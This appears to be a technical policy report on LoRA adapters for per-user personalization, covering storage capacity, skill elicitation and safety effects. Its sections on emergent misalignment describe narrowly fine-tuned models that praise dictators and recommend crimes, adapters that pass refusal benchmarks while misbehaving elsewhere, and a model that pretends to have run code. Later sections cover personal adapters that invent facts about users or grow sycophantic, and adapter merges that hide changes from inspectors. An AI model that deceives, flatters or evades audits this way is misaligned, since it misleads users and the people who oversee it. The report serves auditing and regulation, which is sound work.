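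Small adapters are less dependable than these results suggest. Mind Lab also trained Qwen3-8B on math 216 times, using nine ranks, four batch sizes and six random seeds for each combination. Averaged over batch sizes, the gain was about 10 points at ranks 16 and 32, 5 points at rank 256, and 0.2 points at rank 1. But the best rank-1 runs came close to the best runs at ranks 16 and 32, so rank 1 was evidently large enough, but training often failed to find a good solution. Thinking Machines Lab probably saw better results at rank 1 partly because it searched for a good learning rate.

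Mind Lab then fixed much of the problem without enlarging the adapter, by starting training from the directions in which the frozen matrix acts most weakly instead of from random values. With ordinary LoRA, rank-1 training changed Qwen3-8B's score by between +15% and −18%, depending on the batch size. With the new starting values, the score rose by 17% to 21% at every batch size. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average pass rate of rank-1 adapters rose from 24.0% to 35.5%. The old and new adapters are the same size, so how much an adapter can add under a size cap also depends on how good the training recipe is.

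### Facts that the base has never seen

Tan and colleagues, who measured how many bits an adapter can store, also ran an experiment that almost perfectly separates drawing out what a model already has from adding something new. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B with supervised training and, separately, with reinforcement learning. The model answered questions about personnel records, usually with the answer in the prompt. For a few planted questions, the answer was a random code that appeared only as a training target.

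Supervised training and reinforcement learning both reached 100% on ordinary questions that the model hadn't seen in training. Supervised training also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none. This is expected, because the model has to guess a code correctly before it can receive a reward for it. When a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 attempts at it during reinforcement learning and was right at most ten times.

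The assistant in the running example learns by supervised training on each user's conversations, so its adapters can pick up private facts. How many they can hold depends on the measure used. Mind Lab had adapters on Qwen3 models store the contents of a set of slots, then asked questions about those contents, including entries that Mind Lab had later corrected. Over 263 runs, accuracy was close to perfect when the adapter had to store less than one token per 1,000 trained parameters, but fell to almost zero above one token per 100.

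For an adapter with 21 million numbers, the limit would lie between 21,000 and 210,000 tokens, or 2 to 21 days of one user's conversations. Tan and colleagues' bit counts suggest a much higher limit, at least nine months of conversations at 4 bits a token or three years at 1 bit. Both estimates can be right, because an adapter can raise the probability the model assigns to a text without enabling it to answer questions about every detail. For answering questions, the assistant's limit is probably closer to 2 days than to 21, because its adapters apply only to attention matrices, and Mind Lab's adapters retained more per trained number in the feedforward layers.

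Other studies also found that rank affects how much an adapter can store. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) found that memorization in Qwen3-8B follows a power law, rising with rank and falling with the length of the text. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), recall at a fixed rank got worse as the number of stored items grew, and low ranks failed sooner. A legal cap on adapter size therefore roughly limits how many facts an adapter can store.

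Storing text in an adapter can also damage the model's other abilities. In one of Mind Lab's comparisons on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, a method that writes context into LoRA weights raised the score on questions about long conversations from 40.8 to 48.1 but lowered the score on graduate-level science from 39.4 to 29.3. The average over five benchmarks fell slightly below the untouched model's. This supports Mind Lab's plan to keep most facts outside the adapters.

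### Learning a new procedure

A skill can also be new to the base model. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, tried to teach small Qwen models to follow customer-service procedures. They drew each procedure as a flowchart with decision points and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write example conversations that followed it. They trained the Qwen models on these conversations without ever showing them the flowcharts. Each trained model handled 200 simulated customers, and Claude graded the results from 1 to 5. "Task success" in the table means the model followed the procedure correctly to a suitable end.

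| Procedure and base model | Task success, full fine-tuning | Task success, rank 32 | Task success, rank 128 | Energy that rank 128 can capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps), 3B | 4.11 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 42.5% |
| Zoom support (14 steps), 8B | 4.50 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 50.8% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps), 8B | 4.47 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 43.0% |

On travel booking, the adapted models reached an end in at least 95% of conversations, but often by skipping decisions or leaving out required information. They had learned how such conversations sound but not the procedure. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations, full fine-tuning still did better everywhere, but by a smaller margin. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.32 for task success, compared with 3.64 for the rank-32 adapter.

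Dennis and colleagues attribute the failure to how widely the full update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) is spread. In the 3B model, the 128 largest singular components of each matrix's update held 42.5% of its energy on average, and by the Eckart–Young theorem no rank-128 adapter can capture more of that update. They conclude that the limit is structural and that a better optimizer or learning rate couldn't remove it.

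That conclusion is too strong, because an adapter can capture most of an update's energy and still miss its useful behavior. Suppose an update has two pieces, with singular values 3 and 1. The larger piece responds only to inputs that never occur in the task, and the smaller one corrects the model's answer. Keeping only the larger piece would capture 90% of the energy but none of the useful behavior, which all comes from the smaller piece. An adapter can also work as well as the full update without resembling it.

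In the study, the share of the full update's energy that an adapter could match was only loosely related to its score. On Zoom support, a rank-32 adapter could match at most 28.8% of the energy, yet it scored 3.99 against 4.50 for full fine-tuning. On travel booking, a rank-128 adapter could match up to 42.5% but scored about half as much as full fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to cut the full update down to its 128 strongest components and measure how well that model handles customers.

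The training settings may explain part of the failure. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks and set LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ to twice the rank. By Mind Lab's analysis, the size of the first training steps is proportional to

$$\eta\,\frac{\alpha^2}{r}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ the rank. With $\alpha = 2r$, this becomes $4\eta r$, so the rank-128 adapter started with steps eight times as large as the rank-16 adapter's. This could be why the travel scores fell as the rank rose. Mind Lab saw a similar decline at high ranks when it scaled $\alpha$ in proportion to rank on a math task.

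Overfitting is another possibility. The travel adapters trained for 20 passes over the data, but the rank-32 adapter's loss on held-out conversations was lowest after the third pass. That loss was 0.81, lower than full fine-tuning's 0.89, so the adapter is unlikely to have trained too little. Dennis and colleagues think it had learned to predict wording instead of decisions, which seems plausible. But they describe choosing the best checkpoint by held-out loss only for full fine-tuning. If they tested the adapters after the last pass, the comparison put LoRA at an unnecessary disadvantage.

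The study is good evidence that common LoRA settings can fail to teach a small model a complicated new procedure, but much weaker evidence that no adapter of rank 128 could succeed. Dennis and colleagues note that they tested only customer-service procedures and Qwen models, and that higher ranks in the feedforward layers might narrow the gap.

### Training loss and the older view of LoRA

A comparison of adapter ranks on Gemma-2-9B is easier to interpret because little besides the rank changed. Prasanth K trained adapters for the attention matrices on 10,000 instructions and example answers, with three passes through the data.

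| Rank | Trained numbers | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 million | 1.127 |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 1.095 |
| 16 | 17.9 million | 1.049 |
| 32 | 35.8 million | 0.991 |

The model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 32% to 37% with eight times as many trained parameters. Higher rank clearly helped the model fit its training data, but part of the gain may be memorization, because the loss was measured on texts that the model had been trained on three times. Dennis and colleagues' results show that even a lower loss on new text can go with worse behavior.

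*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), the best-known statement of LoRA's limits, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and math. The training data was about 100,000 prompts with answers in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of text in the other. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the base model's existing abilities.

Later work found that whether a small adapter is enough depends on how much data it has to absorb. Thinking Machines Lab tried ranks from 1 to 512 on two supervised datasets of the kind companies use after pretraining. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones kept up at first but then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. The adapters also had to cover the feedforward layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feedforward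 adapter with 240 million.

The old result still holds for very large datasets. At about one bit per token, 20 billion tokens contain up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of the same Llama model has 700 million numbers, which can store about 1.4 billion bits at 2 bits each. This comparison overstates the shortage, because a model doesn't need to memorize a text to learn from it. The assistant's adapters train on only 10,000 tokens a night, or about 10,000 bits, which is far less than they can store. If they learn slowly, it will be because they correct only attention matrices, and the provider could fix that without making the files larger.

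### Telling the two apart

It is often unclear whether an adapter added an ability or the base model already had it. Mind Lab trained a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-235B for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and the average score rose from 0.646 to 0.845. On tasks that involve heating an object, it rose from 0.316 to 0.737. Although this looks like a new procedural skill, which Dennis and colleagues' adapters failed to learn, the adapter may mostly have made the base model more reliable. The base model already succeeded at some of these tasks and is about 30 times as large as Dennis and colleagues' largest model.

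Some researchers now try to measure the difference between drawing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal framework based on how much generalizable information a model picks up in training. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to experiments and finds that drawing out and teaching leave different patterns. When a model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can be enough for it to reach much of its maximum performance.

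*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical test. It trains only a random fraction of an adapter's numbers and compares how much of a behavior the model learns with how much it learns from training the whole adapter. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code, although this is hard to trigger with prompts. When only 5% of the adapter was trained, the model learned to do this 64% as strongly as when all of it was trained. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search for prompts had never found in the model. Training the whole adapter removed the difference, because the model could then learn all three behaviors. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions.

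### What a size cap would permit

A cap on adapter size limits how many new facts an adapter can store much more than it limits the skill it can add. The same cap also allows larger gains in skill when the base model is stronger. Morris and colleagues found that training 16 numbers gave the 3B model 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7B model 66%. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* shows the same trend with supervised training. Training on 29 worked examples from DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance in a 32B Qwen model, but helped the 1.5B and 7B versions little or made them worse. A rank-1 adapter was also enough for substantial gains at 32B.

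Storage per trained number doesn't seem to grow in the same way. Tan and colleagues measured 2.2 bits on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.0 bits on Qwen2.5-1.5B. If this holds for much larger models, a 42-megabyte adapter will store about as much on next year's base as on this year's, but it may bring out far more skill. The provider could replace the base, keep every adapter the same size and still comply with a cap that legislators chose with a weaker model in mind.

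Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this. A limit that excluded TinyLoRA's 13 numbers would have to be below 26 bytes, which would also rule out any useful personal adapter. A regulator worried about skill should instead train small adapters on each new base and test which skills they bring out. These tests would also help define the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill.

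Such a test can show that an ability is present, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is absent. A tester who trained one ordinary rank-1 adapter on Qwen3-8B could easily have seen no improvement in math, while an adapter of the same size with Mind Lab's better starting values produced a gain of almost 20%.

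## How much a small adapter can change values and safety behavior

Experiments since 2025 show that even very small adapters can change a model's behavior far beyond their intended purpose. Some have made a well-behaved model hostile on subjects that never came up in training. Ordinary personalization has had milder and less consistent side effects. These findings make a safe harbor for per-user adapters harder to justify than it would be if an adapter changed only what it was meant to change, such as the model's writing style.

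### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the experiment that started this research, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Such responses made up 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared.

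In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on a frozen 48-layer model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Such an adapter takes up tens of kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the 42-megabyte user adapter in the running example. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice about extreme sports.

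Different training data seems to move the model in much the same internal direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and suppressed bad behavior across models. Nadaf later measured a similarity of 0.90 between the directions in independently trained misaligned models, compared with a chance baseline of 0.11.

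Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model with risky financial advice. Both a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter on many more matrices misaligned the model. The rank-1 adapter had a scaling constant of 256, compared with 64 for the larger one, which may have compensated for its lower rank.

Rao and colleagues also found the effect brittle. Training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to cure the model and protect it from later bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the cured model again. They also couldn't reproduce the sudden internal shift that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment, so an inspector might not find one in the adapter's training history.

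A side result is probably more important for regulators. The misaligned models showed no strong sign of trouble on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, because their answers to such requests had barely changed. The misalignment appeared in their answers to innocent questions. Such an adapter could easily pass a safety test that only checks whether the assistant refuses harmful requests.

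### A switch in the frozen weights

One row and one column could be enough to misalign a model if its frozen weights already contain a reckless policy, as in the earlier example of a switch between two policies.

Nadaf tested this on the frozen Qwen model before any bad training. He gave the model the same answer twice, first after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, then after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal state came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and kept the four strongest directions in each. The sets of directions overlapped by an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, so the model represents recklessness similarly whether the subject is code or sports.

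Nadaf then blocked these directions throughout a new round of bad training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model without any bad training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These directions are about as close to the imagined switch as one could expect in a real model.

The evidence still comes from one model. Nadaf's own fine-tunes also did not reproduce the original control result. Versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the same code presented as course material gave 4.5 to 8.0%. The role of implied intent is therefore less clear in this model than in GPT-4o. Blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data.

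It may also be hard to teach a model only the narrow behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find one that fit the training data equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. The internal changes on training prompts overlapped considerably with those on unrelated prompts.

### Which models are susceptible

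Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained 104 rank-32 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions from the same field as the training data. If a model behaves badly at a rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterward, its score is

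$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

or the fraction of the remaining room for bad behavior that the adapter used up. For example, if a model deceives on 60% of the test items and the adapter has a score of 0.425, the new rate is 0.60 + 0.425 × 0.40, or 77%. (Deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before training.)

| Model | Average score, all behaviors | Score for deception | Change in capability (points) |
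|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Some of Ministral's high score may come from a general loss of ability, which also produces wrong answers.

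The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to where the adapters were applied. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the adapters did not change the corresponding part of the other 48. An adapter that also changed that part might have a larger effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each adapter only once, with a single configuration.

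Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, but Schreiber and Goldstein found one in 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two rank-32 adapters per model on insecure code, using different random seeds, and compared them with adapters trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. The two studies are compatible because the correlation comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. Training on bad medical advice was much more dangerous and misaligned all 12 models.

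In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size as the base model in the running example, became significantly misaligned with one random seed but not with the other. A regulator who approved the provider's training recipe after one good result would therefore have little reason to trust other adapters trained with that recipe.

The usual misalignment test can also miss harmful changes. Averaged over the eight models, adapters trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A provider could therefore report a misalignment rate of zero for an adapter that discriminates against some groups.

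### Countermeasures

The easiest countermeasure is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each adapter every few steps and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In the seven runs with misalignment, the last copy saved before it appeared had learned 93% of the task on average. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such copies, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the model's misalignment. Neither method works when the training data too closely resembles the harmful behavior. In training on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and no copy saved before then had learned even 90% of the task.

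Suppressing misalignment inside the model during training also does not always help. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on internal features linked to misalignment. After two training passes through a set of bad financial advice, the penalized model still gave about 32% misaligned answers. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a way to correct a finished adapter, guided by the difference between a model before and after safety training. The correction made attacks much less successful but does not formally guarantee safe behavior.

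*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common countermeasures: mixing good data with the bad, training on good examples afterward, and inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for the bad behavior to the training prompts so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Each can make a model look safe on standard tests while it still misbehaves in contexts that resemble the bad training data.

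This could easily happen with the assistant. Suppose a user keeps accepting reckless investment tips in exchanges of about 150 tokens. Over 90 nights, the adapter could be trained on 6,000 of these exchanges, as many examples as in Rao and colleagues' financial dataset. A real user would also ask about recipes and emails, and this harmless material might keep the adapter well behaved on general questions but not on questions about money, so a nightly test would have to include conversations like the user's own.

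### Storing one user's facts

Most users would never supply anything so harmful, but cheap fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes even when the data is harmless. The evidence on how often harmless data has this effect is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which benign fine-tuning raised harmful responses by 6.5%, while Domingues and colleagues found that their benign adapters caused almost no misalignment.

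An adapter can also do damage unrelated to safety. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained rank-64 adapters to store invented facts about 20 users, such as the name of a cardiologist. The base model had 1.2 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Li measured how well the model predicted 262,000 tokens of text unrelated to the users. The average loss rose by 1.78 bits per byte, more than tripling, and the increase for individual users ranged from 0.44 to 3.74.

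Li's explanation is that a LoRA adapter can't confine a change to particular text. Training makes "Vasquez" more likely after "my cardiologist is Dr." by changing how the attention matrices respond to certain directions, but other text also activates those directions. Li proposes storing facts instead in an Engram model, which has a large lookup table and uses the last few tokens of the text to determine which rows to read. Storing one fact changes about 16 rows, which the model reads only when the tokens that select them appear. This raised the loss on unrelated text by only 0.00005 bits per byte.

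Li designed the rival method, and the comparison used an unusually fragile base with 1,500 training steps per fact. On four ordinary instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, per-user adapters improved answers to indirect questions about the user on average. They made those answers worse for at most 20% of users, compared with 85% on the small base. Li thinks a strong base hides the damage, which is plausible, but indirect questions about a user don't measure the effect on unrelated text.

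With the Engram method, the model may miss a fact if the user words the question differently, and it can't combine two stored facts unless a separate adapter supplies that skill. The edited rows would still count as a modification under the definition proposed earlier for adapters. They are a better candidate for a safe harbor only because their effects are much easier to locate.

### Made-up answers, flattery and weaker refusals

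A personal adapter can also make an assistant too confident about its user. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared adapters on Qwen3-4B with retrieval, which searches a user's conversation history and puts relevant passages in the prompt. The test used 50 invented users, each with a conversation history, and asked about facts that were in the history and facts that were not.

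| Setup | Correct on facts in the history | Correctly said that a fact was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with an instruction to admit ignorance | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Per-user adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Per-user adapter, with a similar instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The adapter recalled more facts than retrieval did (Deng elsewhere gives its recall as 56.3%, which is still higher). But when there was nothing to recall, it usually made something up. The base model did this almost as often, so the adapter was not the main cause, but it made the problem more dangerous because a user who gets many correct personal answers has more reason to believe an invented one. An instruction in the prompt fixed about half of the problem.

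*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) similarly reports that the unmodified model declined to answer 15% of factual questions, while models trained on new facts almost never declined. Adding differently worded versions of the new facts to the training data did less damage to truthfulness.

Deng's adapters also failed at a simple task with real data, predicting a user's product rating from 1 to 5. They were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 59.5% of the time. A fifth of their answers broke the required format. When Deng reduced the rank to 8, the reported accuracy rose to 100%, which is suspiciously high for predicting opinions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that heavy training can disrupt instruction-following than that small adapters predict ratings well.

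Flattery is a more obvious danger for a system that learns from answers its user liked. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm replies raised sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 11 percentage points and made the model less accurate. If users accept warm answers more often, the assistant's nightly training could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

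Personalization doesn't always make a model more agreeable about facts, though. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models that had personal information in their context. On philosophy questions, eight of the nine agreed with a user's wrong answer about as often with personalization as without it, and on law questions seven did. Accuracy fell when the user stated a wrong opinion, whether or not the model had other information about the user. None of these models had a personal adapter, so the result doesn't rule out that an adapter could learn flattery from months of answers the user accepted.

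Some providers would train a personal reward model, which scores possible answers by how much one person would like them, and use it to guide the assistant. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to learn individual preferences and found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. The tests were on preference models rather than chat assistants, so the effect on an assistant would depend on how closely it followed the scores.

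Text memories can also weaken safety. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories, assistants with stored memories complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memories, even though the memories were harmless. Detailed memories of past events generally weakened safety more than abstract summaries did. A ban that covers only weight changes would not address this problem.

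### Intruder dimensions

Apart from what the training data teaches, LoRA tends to change weight matrices differently than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of each matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing directions, but LoRA often added strong new ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals.

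A direction counts as an intruder only if its cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. This can happen in a large matrix because a new direction can be slightly similar to thousands of original ones without being very similar to any. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B after LoRA training on code or math at ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048 on math. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, meaning that the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text like its original training data, they weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In one math-trained model, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the math task by only 0.1%. Weakening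 original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders were part of the cause.

This work shows that intruders can harm general language ability outside the training task, but it didn't test honesty, refusals or values. After a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, despite the intruders. But the researchers also trained the small model RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added more intruders, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones, especially at low ranks.

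The results support keeping adapters separate, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend. The assistant's provider updates one rank-8 adapter every night, so the correction to each matrix never exceeds rank 8. Merging a new rank-8 adapter every night could raise the rank to 80 after ten nights.

### When removing an adapter undoes the harm

A provider can accept all of this and still argue that adapters are safer than changes to the base model, because a bad adapter affects only the users who load it and removing it restores the base exactly. Both points are correct under certain conditions.

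The provider can restore the base model exactly if it still has an unmodified copy of the base weights, even if it merged the adapter into another copy.

Deleting a misaligned adapter may not be enough to reset the assistant. Suppose an assistant with such an adapter has given reckless financial advice for a month and the user has accepted much of it. Those answers are now in the training history and perhaps in the text memory, so if the provider trains a new adapter on the same history, the bad behavior may well return. A proper reset has to remove the affected conversations too, or restore an adapter and a history from before the trouble began.

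Loading each adapter only for its own user limits who receives its answers, but those answers can still harm other people. For example, a landlord's adapter could learn to discriminate against tenants. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment can pass from one model to another trained on its outputs. Deleting the adapter doesn't undo these effects or recall emails the assistant has already sent.

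Someone also has to notice when an adapter is faulty. If one in 100,000 of ten million adapters were faulty, 100 people would be affected, and each might notice only that the assistant agrees with them a little too readily.

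## How small adapters add up to large changes

Limits on rank, size or test scores apply to one adapter at a time. A provider that runs ten million adapters and updates them nightly can keep each one small and still change the assistant a great deal, because adapters can accumulate, combine and shape later models.

### Merging one adapter after another

If a provider merges an adapter into the base weights and trains a new one on top, the two corrections add up. For any two matrices,

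$$\text{rank}(M + N) \le \text{rank}(M) + \text{rank}(N)$$

and the two sides are equal if the corrections have no directions in common. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

adds two matrices of rank 1 to get one of rank 2. If the second correction only repeats the first, the rank stays at 1.

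A 4096 by 4096 matrix has a rank of at most 4096, so 512 successive rank-8 adapters can add up to a full-rank change if each one acts in new directions. The assistant's matrices are twice as wide, so they would need 1,024 adapters, which would take a little under three years at one per night. A sum of that many adapters can equal any change to the matrix, including one from full fine-tuning.

*ReLoRA* (Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues, 2023) used this property to save memory when training language models from scratch. It first trains all the weights for a while, then freezes most of them and trains a rank-128 adapter. Every few thousand steps, it merges the adapter into the weights and starts a new one. It also discards 99% of the optimizer's running averages, which would otherwise push the new adapter in the same directions as the old one.

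Lialin and colleagues compared methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Full training reached 16.83 and a single LoRA adapter reached 18.23, both after 23 billion tokens. ReLoRA reached 17.27, closing about two thirds of the gap between them.

Much of ReLoRA's success comes from the initial full training. On a 130-million-parameter model, that training alone lowered LoRA's perplexity from 34.17 to 25.46, and merging and restarting lowered it only slightly further, to 25.04. When Lialin and colleagues merged more often, about every 100 steps, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with rare merges. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 512 tiny merges would achieve the full change that is arithmetically possible. But an assistant's base model has already had its full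 training, so a provider would start with that benefit.

The base is frozen between merges, so an inspector who visited then would find an ordinary frozen model with a small adapter. The inspector would need a hash of the base weights from the day of release to detect the earlier merges.

### One evolving adapter or a growing stack

A provider could produce the same sum without changing the base file by keeping every old adapter and loading them all together. For one 4096 by 4096 matrix, 512 rank-8 adapters hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix. The provider could instead keep updating a single adapter, which never exceeds its original rank.

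In *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these two designs and proposed PESO, an improvement to the second. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon reviews to predict each customer's next item, then updated it on later reviews in chronological order. All customers shared the same adapters, so the study does not test per-user adapters, but it does include returning customers whose tastes had changed. The table shows how often the correct item was among the model's ten suggestions.

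| Method | Musical instruments | Movies and TV | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 2.16% | 2.31% | 2.83% |
| Stack of frozen adapters, each new one trained from scratch | 2.15% | 1.30% | 4.02% |
| One adapter, updated repeatedly | 2.53% | 2.47% | 5.57% |
| PESO | 2.68% | 2.51% | 5.69% |

The stack did worse than the single adapter in every category, and on movies it did much worse than no updates. Yoo and colleagues think the frozen adapters mix outdated preferences with ones that still hold, so later training can't easily separate them. Most of the stack's disadvantage disappeared when each new adapter started from the previous one's values. The disadvantage was also smaller when each update covered different customers. A personal assistant always learns from the same person, so its provider would probably prefer to keep updating one adapter.

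PESO adds a penalty for moving away from the adapter's previous version. In a simplified version of the method, each update moves the adapter in a given direction by the fraction

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}$$

of the distance between its old value and the value that best fits the new data. Here $\sigma^2$ is how strongly the new data bears on that direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 2, the adapter moves 20% of the way. If the data doesn't bear on a direction at all, the adapter keeps its old value there.

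This helps the adapter retain what it has learned but doesn't keep it near the base. If every night's data points to the same target, the adapter covers $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of the distance in ten nights. A legal limit on how far an adapter may move in one night would have the same weakness, because each night's limit would start from the previous night's adapter. To limit the total change, a regulator would have to measure it from the base.

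### Pooling users' adapters

So far, each user's adapter has learned only from that user. This works badly for new users, who have little data, so some researchers build a new user's adapter partly from other users' adapters.

*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first sorts existing users into groups with similar histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group. For a new user, it averages the parameters of the two adapters that best match that user, giving more weight to the closer match. It merges this average into the base model, freezes the result, and trains a rank-4 adapter on top using the new user's data.

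They tested this with Llama-3-8B on several tasks, each with 100 users who had short histories and had not contributed to the bank of adapters. In the table, "own data" means the new user's data.

| Method | Movie tagging (accuracy) | Product ratings (average error) | News headlines (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-4 adapter from own data | 29.2% | 0.351 | 0.176 |
| Earlier method with one adapter per user | 41.7% | 0.243 | 0.214 |
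| Blend of other users' adapters | 36.1% | 0.234 | 0.237 |
| Blend plus rank-4 adapter from own data | 44.4% | 0.198 | 0.240 |

On headlines, nearly all of the improvement came from the blend rather than the user's own data. The blend alone also beat the rank-4 adapter on the other two tasks. A "personal" adapter built this way may therefore get more of its improvement from other people's data than from its user's.

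Pooling also weakens any safety test of the original adapters. Li and colleagues describe the blend as a weighted average of parameters. If this means averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, equal weights give

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}$$

The last two products don't appear in either original adapter, so two adapters that pass a test separately could still behave unexpectedly when blended.

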